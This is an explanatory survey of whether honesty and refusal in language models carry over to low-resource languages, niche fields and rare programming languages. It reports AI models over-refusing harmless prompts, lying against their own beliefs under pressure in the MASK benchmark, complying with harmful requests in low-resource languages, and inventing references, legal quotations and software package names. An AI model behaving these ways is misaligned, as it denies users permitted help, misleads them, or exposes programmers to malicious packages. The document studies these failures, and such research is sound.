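# Do Honesty and Safety Behaviors Transfer to Low-Resource Programming Languages and Domains?

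## What it means for honesty and refusal to transfer

Large language models first learn to write text and code from very large collections of both, in a stage called pre-training. English makes up the largest share of the text, and a few popular programming languages make up most of the code. Developers then train the models further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, decline harmful requests and express doubt where they are likely to be wrong. A behavior transfers when a model learns it mainly in one language or field but also shows it in others. Anyone who uses a model outside the languages and subjects its developers concentrated on has reason to care how far honesty and refusal transfer.

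Suppose a programmer asks a model for a short Python program. The code runs, and the model warns the programmer where it is unsure of a library function. The programmer then asks for the same program in Racket, a less common language. This time the code fails, and the model gives no warning. Something close to this happens in Yoruba. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on instruction datasets that contained no Yoruba, then tested them on multiple-choice questions in Yoruba. Training raised their confidence but did not change their accuracy. For programming, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in six models across 37 languages, with more overconfidence in COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript.

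### Calibration, refusal and fabrication

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. Researchers measure confidence either by reading the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, as Huang and colleagues did, or by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The two measures can differ, and it is still unclear whether the stated numbers can be trusted.

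The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard formula. One sorts the answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

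Here $n$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in group $m$. In an example with 100 answers, the model gives 60 at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the difference is 0.15. It gives the other 40 at a confidence of 0.6 and gets 20 right, so the accuracy is 0.5 and the difference is 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. If 28 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, the model would have been underconfident in that group by 0.10, and the ECE would still be 0.13. ECE also doesn't measure skill. A model that guessed at random among four options and always gave its confidence as 0.25 would have an ECE close to zero.

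Refusal means declining a request because answering it could do harm. To measure it, researchers send a model harmful requests and have people or, more often, another language model classify the answers. The compliance rate, which Ivanova (2026) uses in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. The attack success rate, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) define it in *How I Aligned Your Model*, counts only the harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. The two measures can give quite different results. For one open model given requests in Belarusian, Ivanova found a compliance rate of 24% but an attack success rate of 16%.

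Neither rate means much without a count of over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns away, since a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the open model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful prompts. It also refused 31.8% of harmless prompts with the same wording around different key terms. (Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.)

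Fabrication means presenting something that does not exist as real, such as a software package, a court ruling, or a journal article. In principle, it can be measured by looking up each name in a model's answers in a registry or catalog and reporting the share that cannot be found. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer should abstain, which means saying that it does not know. Abstention and refusal can have identical wording ("I can't help with that"), and developers sometimes call both refusal. Graders still have to separate them, because a model that declines to explain an obscure statute for lack of knowledge gives no evidence of how it handles dangerous requests.

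### Lack of skill is not dishonesty

Tests of honesty can easily end up measuring knowledge instead. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's own belief in a setting where it would mislead someone, and counted a sincerely reported false belief only as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to score lower for honesty (−0.60), so greater accuracy is poor evidence of greater honesty.

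Lying in this sense doesn't cover all the failures that concern users of rare languages. A model that invents a Racket package may have no belief about that package for its answer to contradict. Calibration and non-fabrication belong to a looser idea of honesty, which is that an answer should not convey more certainty than the model's record supports. By that standard, failing a task in a rare language is not dishonest in itself. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in English at a confidence of 0.9, but only 50% of the time in Yoruba. If its confidence in Yoruba drops to 0.5, its calibration has transferred even though its skill has not, and Yoruba speakers can still rely on its warnings. If its confidence stays at 0.9, its calibration has failed too.

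Refusal needs a similar distinction. A model with a poor grasp of a language may respond to a harmful request with a garbled or irrelevant answer, which is harmless but isn't a refusal. *The Language Barrier* (2024) scores harmfulness and relevance separately, and finds that models gave harmful answers more often and relevant answers less often in lower-resource languages. Garbled answers count as safe in an attack success rate but as compliance in a compliance rate calculated as one minus the refusal rate, so some graders put unusable answers in a separate category. If a model is safe only because it doesn't understand a request, that safety is also likely to disappear as the model gets better at the language.

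### What makes a language or subject rare

A low-resource language is one with little text or code available for training. The most common measure for human languages comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabeled text and how many labeled datasets each has. It uses Wikipedia pages to estimate the amount of unlabeled text, and counts the labeled datasets (text to which people have added answers or categories) in two large catalogs. It doesn't give the number of languages in class 3, which *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) puts at 28.

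| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some unlabeled text, almost no labeled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | A small set of labeled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labeled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
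| 4 | Much unlabeled text, less labeled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

A language's number of speakers is a poor predictor of its class. When Joshi and colleagues compared Dutch and Somali, Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and Somali 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles to Somali's 5,500, and 69 catalog entries to Somali's two. Yoruba, with 47 million speakers, is in class 2, while Ivanova lists Belarusian, with 5 million, in class 3. Languages' shares of the wider web are also out of proportion to their shares of speakers. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Chinese has 14.3% of the world's speakers but 5.6% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often train on, while English has 18.5%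 of speakers and 42.1% of pages. Researchers still use the six classes, although they date from 2020 and some languages have gained data since.

The usual proxy for how much training data exists in a programming language is its number of public repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) counted 21.5 million for Python in July 2025, against 22,200 for Racket, 2,900 for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit. They call Racket low-resource and Gleam and MoonBit no-resource, meaning that models have had virtually no training data in them. The low-resource label is loose, since it also covers R, with 981,000 repositories. Public counts also miss the proprietary languages that companies develop for their own use, which may be entirely absent from a model's training data.

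Text can also be rare in training data because of its script. Speakers of Tajik and Farsi can largely understand one another, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Farsi the Arabic one, so a model trained on plenty of Farsi may get less help with Tajik than the similarity between the languages suggests. Hindi raises a similar issue because many people type it in Latin letters. In specialist fields, the facts can be rare even when the language is common. For example, a question about the case law of a small jurisdiction may be in English but concern matters that the training text hardly mentions.

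### Why post-training is mostly in English

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows: people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model toward the kind that people prefer. Refusal comes from examples in which the good answer to a harmful request is to decline it. Abstention can come from examples too. For Meta's Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a procedure for making them:

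- take a passage from the pre-training text and have the model write a factual question about it
- sample several answers to the question and check them against the passage
- where the answers are informative but consistently wrong, train the model to decline the question instead

The aim was for the model to "know what it knows". But a procedure that starts from pre-training passages will produce few examples in a language with few passages, unless the developers add more.

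General English made up 82% of the human comparisons used to train Llama 3, code 7%, and other human languages 5%. The developers gathered high-quality instruction data in seven of those other languages, which did not include Yoruba, and prioritized about ten programming languages, which did not include Racket. These figures date from 2024, and few developers publish such figures, but the mix of languages in public datasets has not changed much. *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) still describes fine-tuning data as overwhelmingly English-centric, and its remedy adds Italian, French, Spanish and German, which all have plenty of data.

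Safety data are especially hard to collect in languages other than English. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that native speakers are slow and costly to recruit and that machine translation misses local context. A well-aligned model will also often refuse to translate a harmful prompt, even when the translation is meant to train another model to refuse it. Developers therefore rely on English safety training to carry over to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that refusal does not carry over reliably.

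### The transfer gap

The transfer gap is the difference in a behavior between a reference language, usually English or Python, and the language under test. The behavior can be measured by expected calibration error (ECE), the compliance rate or the share of fabricated names. A model may do better in the language under test than in the reference language. When Neuwinger and colleagues translated harmful prompts from English into other languages, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% for Olmo 3.1, an open model, but fell from 13.0% to 5.3% for Llama 3.3.

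A raw gap between languages can mislead if the questions differ in difficulty, so careful studies ask the same questions in both languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 25 models and 14 languages, and defined the gap as the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy. In Arabic, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower than in English but confidence was only 1.8 points lower, so overconfidence grew by 2.3 points. If confidence had also fallen by 4.1 points, the gap would have been zero despite the lower accuracy.

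The same question may be easy for a model in English and hard for it in Yoruba, so using identical questions does not fully separate the effect of language from that of difficulty. If a model's confidence is always 0.9, its ECE is zero on English questions it gets right 90% of the time, and 0.4 on questions it gets right half the time, whether they are in English or Yoruba. Comparing the easy English questions with the Yoruba ones would suggest that calibration is tied to English, but this model is overconfident about anything it finds hard. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in other languages, but its accuracy was also lower in those languages, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* also leaves open a purely statistical explanation, since a model will look overconfident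 in any language where its test score is low by chance.

The remedy is to compare the languages at equal accuracy, for example by comparing Yoruba questions that the model gets right half the time with English questions that it also gets right half the time. Any remaining difference is better evidence that the language itself matters. For refusal, the equivalent is to compare only requests that the model demonstrably understands in both languages. Matching helps developers find the cause of a gap, which they need to know to choose a fix. The unmatched figure is more relevant to what a Yoruba speaker experiences, because they ask whatever questions come up, easy or hard.

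## Invented references in specialist fields, and why rare facts invite them

When a model invents an answer to an English question about a minor court or a little-studied disorder, it does so because it lacks the fact, not because it misread the language. Researchers can therefore use specialist fields to test honesty without problems of grammar or translation confusing the results. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical theory to test. They argue that pre-training leaves a model prone to false statements about facts that its training text rarely mentions, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. They count any plausible falsehood as a hallucination, including fabrications.

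### Producing true statements is harder than recognizing them

The theory compares two tasks: producing a true statement, and classifying a given statement as true or false. A language model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so it can also serve as a classifier. One picks a cutoff and counts every statement above it as true. Kalai and colleagues set the cutoff at $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements. They then imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of this test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, then

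$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, which is often much smaller than $|\mathcal{E}|$. For example, each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of real text above it. If both corrections are negligible, a model that misclassifies 10% of the test will produce false statements at least 20% of the time.

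The factor of 2 arises because false statements make up half the test, so each one accounts for $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the total. If the classifier wrongly accepts one, the model must give it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, at least twice that share. True statements that the classifier wrongly rejects also add to the error rate. A calibrated model puts as much probability below the cutoff as real text does, so if true statements there get little of it, false ones must get the rest.

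Pre-training tends to make the mismatch $\delta$ small because it rewards a model for giving real text a high probability. If the model put too much or too little probability above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities by a common factor would improve its score. A small $\delta$ means that the model's text is calibrated to real text, which is different from its stated confidence being accurate. A model that always declined when it didn't know would be honest but miscalibrated in this sense.

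### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn how to spell rare words from common ones because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to rely on memory for rare facts like these. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory behind this point. The theory of hallucination quantifies it with the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once in the data, ignoring any "I don't know" answers.

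Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, a singleton rate of 20%. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. The model could say "I don't know", but the text it imitates gives a date in these cases, so a calibrated model guesses one and is right once in 365 times. The expected error rate is therefore 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 20%. The model may well have memorized the birthdays that appear once, but their share indicates how many others are missing altogether.

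Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived an early version of this result. The 2025 version adds questions and abstention, and holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). In the birthday example $2/K$ is 0.005 and the last term is 0.015, so with $\delta = 0$ the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20% here, so the bound is nearly as tight as it could be. With only 10,000 training examples, however, the last term alone is 0.90 and the bound guarantees nothing. For a small field taken by itself, the theorem gives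 a direction to expect and no usable figure.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, which would add to the error rate.
- Nobody could work out the facts from a pattern, and there is only one way to write each of them.
- Users' questions have the same distribution as the questions in the training text.
- The model has been through pre-training only.

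Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable after pretraining. A program that answers only from a fixed database and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

Using simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved its hallucinations.

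References fit the theory less well than birthdays do. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that a published article is usually mentioned several times, on the author's web page, in a CV and in other articles' reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does. Most measurements of fabrication by field count references, so they test the general idea that rare facts lead to errors better than they test the theorem.

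### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose versions that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

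Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to put the charge in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and an abstention scores zero, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The 2025 paper lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the 2026 version. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while a model that is 70% sure loses 0.2. For $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9, and for $t = 0$ there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

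In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with prompts that stated a penalty for errors. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This method lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's from 71% to 61%), so it looked harmful under ordinary grading, but it raised every model's score when the prompt announced a one-point penalty. Without the method, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four averaged below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

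### What the theory predicts for specialist fields

A field is niche for a model when many of its facts appear in the training text once or not at all. A pre-trained model will probably make more false statements in such a field, mostly about details that can't be worked out from general rules, such as case numbers, authors' names or the settings of one manufacturer's industrial controller. It will probably do better on principles that recur across textbooks. Users can make the problem worse by asking about rare facts more often than the training text mentions them, as a lawyer in a small jurisdiction does when asking about local cases.

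The theory does not settle whether a model that learns to abstain in post-training will also abstain in niche fields. If abstention depends on an internal signal of doubt, it should increase in a niche field even without training on that field. But it might instead depend on surface cues, such as the wording of a question or the type of fact it asks for, in which case a model could decline to give an obscure person's birthday and still make up a case number.

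Researchers have looked inside models for shared signals of uncertainty, but a model's answers can also help show whether it abstains because of uncertainty or because of cues in the question. Suppose a model can correctly answer 95% of questions in a popular field and 60% in a niche one. If abstention depends on uncertainty, the model will decline most of the 40% of niche questions it can't answer correctly, and its share of wrong answers will hardly rise. If abstention depends on cues that the niche questions lack, wrong answers could rise from 5% to 40%. Distinguishing the two requires counting abstentions as well as inventions, but most studies of references count only inventions.

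### Invented references by topic

To isolate the effect of research coverage, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) compares three mental disorders within a single discipline: major depression (heavily studied), binge eating disorder (moderately studied) and body dysmorphic disorder (little studied). In June 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews of each disorder, one a general overview and the other on digital treatments, with at least 20 references per review. They then searched for all 176 references in several databases and on publishers' websites.

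| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialized review | Invented, both | Real and free of errors, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |

As the theory suggests, GPT-4o invented far fewer references on depression than on the other two disorders. The results for those two fit the theory less well. More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. The specialized review of body dysmorphic disorder should therefore have had the highest fabrication rate of the six, but its rate was about half that of the binge eating review.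 It was also the only review to fall short of 20 references, which might be a mild form of abstention or chance.

There was only one review per topic, and references in the same review are not independent of one another, so the differences between disorders are less certain than the reported significance level (P = 0.001) implies. Some of the gap may also come from the quota of 20 references, which pushes a model to keep producing references after it has run out of real papers it can recall. That will happen sooner when the literature is small.

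Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *GhostCite*. They asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science, then searched bibliographic databases and the web for the titles of about 332,000 of them. They could not match 50.3% to a real work, and when they checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand, 98% were invalid. Averaged over the models, the unmatched share ranged from 28.8% in computation and language, which includes research on language models, to 80.2% in digital libraries.

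The results for individual models don't support reading this as a ranking of fields by how well the training text covers them. In hardware architecture, DeepSeek invented 8.6% of its references, below its 14.2% average over all fields, while Grok 4 invented 99.2%, above its average of 80.0%. Grok 4 also invented every reference in artificial intelligence, which has an enormous literature. Most of those references recombined the example papers in the prompt, so they resulted from how the model handled the prompt and had little to do with rarity. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much text on each field the models had seen.

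Their results for individual papers are better evidence that rarity matters. The fabrication rate rose with the publication year given in the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025. Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere, though some also came out after the models' training data ended. The real references that kept recurring were to famous papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a study that found the same pattern in GPT-4o, where about 90% of the real references it produced were among the 10% most cited in their field.

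A more striking figure for thinly covered subjects deserves little weight because its source is unclear. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) says that Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 references from four models and found that more than 80% were invented when the prompts concerned lower-income countries. But Linardon and colleagues describe a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues that looked at ten reviews by GPT-3.5 and found similar fabrication rates in the natural sciences (27%) and the humanities (23%). Either there are two studies or one of these descriptions is wrong.

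### Legal questions by court

The prominence of an American case can be measured by the level of its court and by how often other cases cite it. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels: the Supreme Court, the regional Courts of Appeals below it, and the District Courts, where most federal cases begin. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about these cases. On questions with a checkable answer, the models hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. These models are old and the rates will not hold for current ones, but few studies break down errors by prominence in such detail.

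Across all tasks and models combined, hallucination was lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the District Courts. Among Supreme Court cases, it fell sharply for the most cited tenth in every model except Llama 2. By region, the models did best on the influential circuits that include California and New York, but worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A court's prominence among lawyers therefore only partly predicts how well models do on its cases.

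The pooled trend also hides large differences between tasks, as GPT-4's hallucination rates show:

| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of Appeals | District Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Name the judge who wrote the opinion | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Give the case's citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Quote from the opinion, after three worked examples | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Quote from the opinion, with no examples | 31% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

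The first three rows also come from prompts with worked examples. Naming the court is trivial for a Supreme Court case but much harder for a District Court case, where there are 94 courts to choose from, so that row is weak evidence about rarity. For citations, GPT-4 did best on the least prominent courts, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The last two rows help show whether abstention follows doubt or surface cues. Dahl and colleagues count an abstention as a non-hallucination. GPT-4 can hardly have quoted 99.9% of obscure lower-court opinions correctly, so it must have declined to quote nearly all of them. They report that abstentions were rare overall, but this task looks like an exception. GPT-4 declined less often for Supreme Court opinions, which it had presumably seen more of, as expected if abstention follows doubt. But when the prompt included three example questions with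 answers, it invented quotations from most lower-court cases. The same change raised GPT-3.5's hallucination rate from 0% to 100%. The format of the prompt could therefore override whatever signal of doubt these models had.

All four models were also overconfident on average, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was higher for the lower courts. GPT-4 hallucinated less than PaLM 2 but was less well calibrated, with a pooled ECE of 0.190 against 0.057.

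### Abstention and the technical niches

Newer benchmarks do report abstention. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions in AA-Omniscience correctly, the highest accuracy on that test at the time. It also had a hallucination rate of 86%, which means that it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The model therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only 6%. These figures combine all fields, so separate accuracy and abstention figures for each field are needed to tell whether the model declines more often in specialist fields where it knows less.

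The evidence is thinner still for technical niches. None of the studies above counts inventions in hardware description languages (which engineers use to design chips), industrial control or scientific software. The closest evidence is the hardware architecture category in *GhostCite*, which covers references to research papers. An engineer is more likely to need the name of a register, a fault code or the default value of a solver's setting. Many of these details appear in only one manual, which makes them more like birthdays than references, so the theory would predict that models often invent them. This prediction is based on analogy rather than on any count. Invented software packages are easier to check, because public registries list the real ones.

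*GhostCite* also can't show whether models would have abstained, because its prompts required a fixed number of references in a strict format. If a model had instead written that it knew only four papers on the subject, its reply would have been a formatting error, and Xu and colleagues excluded such replies from the fabrication rates.

### Prompts, newer models and search

Narrower prompts don't reliably cause more fabrication. Linardon and colleagues found a clear increase only for binge eating disorder, and the narrower of the two body dysmorphic disorder reviews had less fabrication. However, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that more complex prompts raised the rate in every system it tested. Specialists tend to ask complex questions, so they may see more invented references than a study with simple prompts would suggest, even if their subject is no rarer than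 the study's.

Rates of invented references in published papers are hard to compare across fields because they depend on how much authors rely on language models. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that subject areas on the preprint server arXiv with higher estimated use of language models tended to have higher estimated rates of invented references (a correlation of 0.44). A field with a high rate may just have many authors who use chatbots.

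Newer models fabricate fewer references on the same task. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), two models wrote short papers on 42 topics, and 55% of GPT-3.5's references were invented, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Rates from different studies can't extend that trend because the prompts differ too much, so the 51% of references that GPT-5 invented in *GhostCite* doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-4. A lower overall rate also doesn't show that the gap between fields has narrowed, since the improvement could come entirely from popular subjects.

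Search lets a model look up facts it hasn't memorized, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination. However, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* still found invented references from commercial models and research agents with web access. In *GhostCite*, search had no consistent effect, but Xu and colleagues turned it on together with step-by-step reasoning, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of search. When the 13 models were given 50 valid and 50 invalid references to check with search available, they classified only 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

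None of these studies compares the benefit of search in well-covered and thinly covered fields, so it is still unknown whether retrieval removes the gap. Open web search probably won't, because little-studied subjects have fewer pages to find, and when a search finds nothing, a model's training under ordinary grading still favors guessing over admitting that. A complete catalog is more promising, since a database of court rulings lists an obscure District Court case the same way as a famous Supreme Court one.

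## Invented software packages, by programming language

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other programmers have published. Each language has a public registry for them, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, crates.io for Rust and RubyGems for Ruby. A package hallucination is a reference in generated code to a package that doesn't exist. Looking up the exact name in the registry usually shows whether the package is real. This check works in much the same way for every language, so package names allow an unusually direct comparison of fabrication between common and less common programming languages.

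Invented package names are a security risk because anyone can register one and publish malicious code under it. A programmer who trusts the model's suggestion then installs that code, and *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that an automated coding agent may install and run it too.

The measured rate of invented packages depends on whether a study counts mentions or answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that mention 200 packages, and 10 of those mentions, spread over four answers, are invented. The rate is 5% per mention but 4% per answer. The rate also depends on where the study gets the names. An install command such as `pip install` names a package, but a Python import statement names a module, a unit of code inside a package. The two names can differ. For example, the package `opencv-python` provides the module `cv2`. A researcher who looks up module names in the package registry will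 count some correct code as invented.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models, 14 in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The other half were coding tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of widely used packages. The models wrote 576,000 code samples. The researchers ignored import statements to avoid confusing modules with packages. They collected the names in install commands and asked each model which packages its code required and, separately, which would be useful for the original task.

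Of the 2.23 million package names collected, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. The rate was higher in JavaScript than in Python for all 14 models tested in both languages, averaging 21.3% against 15.8%. The difference was small for GPT-4 Turbo (4.0% against 3.6%) and large for CodeLlama 34B (34.6% against 21.2%).

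Many of these invented names recurred. When the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. The models also had some ability to recognize invented names: three of the four tested were right more than 75% of the time when asked whether a name from their own answers was a valid Python package.

The instructions gave models little room to act on that doubt. When asked which packages would be useful, a model had to begin its reply with a package name, so it couldn't decline to name one. The study therefore measured how often models invent names when they are barely allowed to abstain, as *GhostCite* did for references by setting fixed quotas.

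### Adding Rust

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust, a language for software that must run fast and handle memory safely, such as browsers and operating systems. Each model was given 13 short tasks, each phrased in seven ways and run five times, for a total of 455 answers per language. On average, 14.7% of a model's JavaScript answers included at least one invented package, compared with 23.1% for Python and 24.7% for Rust.

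Rust has the highest average rate, as expected for the language with the least training data, but its rate was higher than Python's in only six of the 11 models and lower in the other five. Python also had a higher rate than JavaScript in nine models, the opposite of the baseline. Krishna and colleagues took names from import statements, so their Python count may include correct code whose module and package names differ. Some of their tasks were also very obscure. One called for a library to draw a schematic on a Tektronix 4051, a 1970s desktop computer, and such a package probably doesn't exist in any of the three languages.

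### Newer models, and the effect of missing answers

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov ran the prompts from the 2024 baseline on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures. For this version, Churilov checked each package name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as invented only if it had not existed when the model produced it. These checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, mainly because earlier versions had counted correct Python imports as invented packages.

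The corrected rates run from 3.6% to 5.0% of mentions, close to the rates of the commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, is no longer an outlier. The order of the five models, however, depends heavily on the unit:

| Model | Invented, per mention | Invented, per answer | No usable code | Invented, per usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.37% |
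| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.14% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the rate per answer by the share of answers that contained usable code. For GPT-5.4-mini, that is 2.15% / (1 − 0.3151) = 3.14%. This model has the lowest rate of the five across all answers, but only because nearly a third of its answers contained no code that could include an invented package. Among usable answers, its rate is the third lowest, after Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and its rate per mention is the highest of the five.

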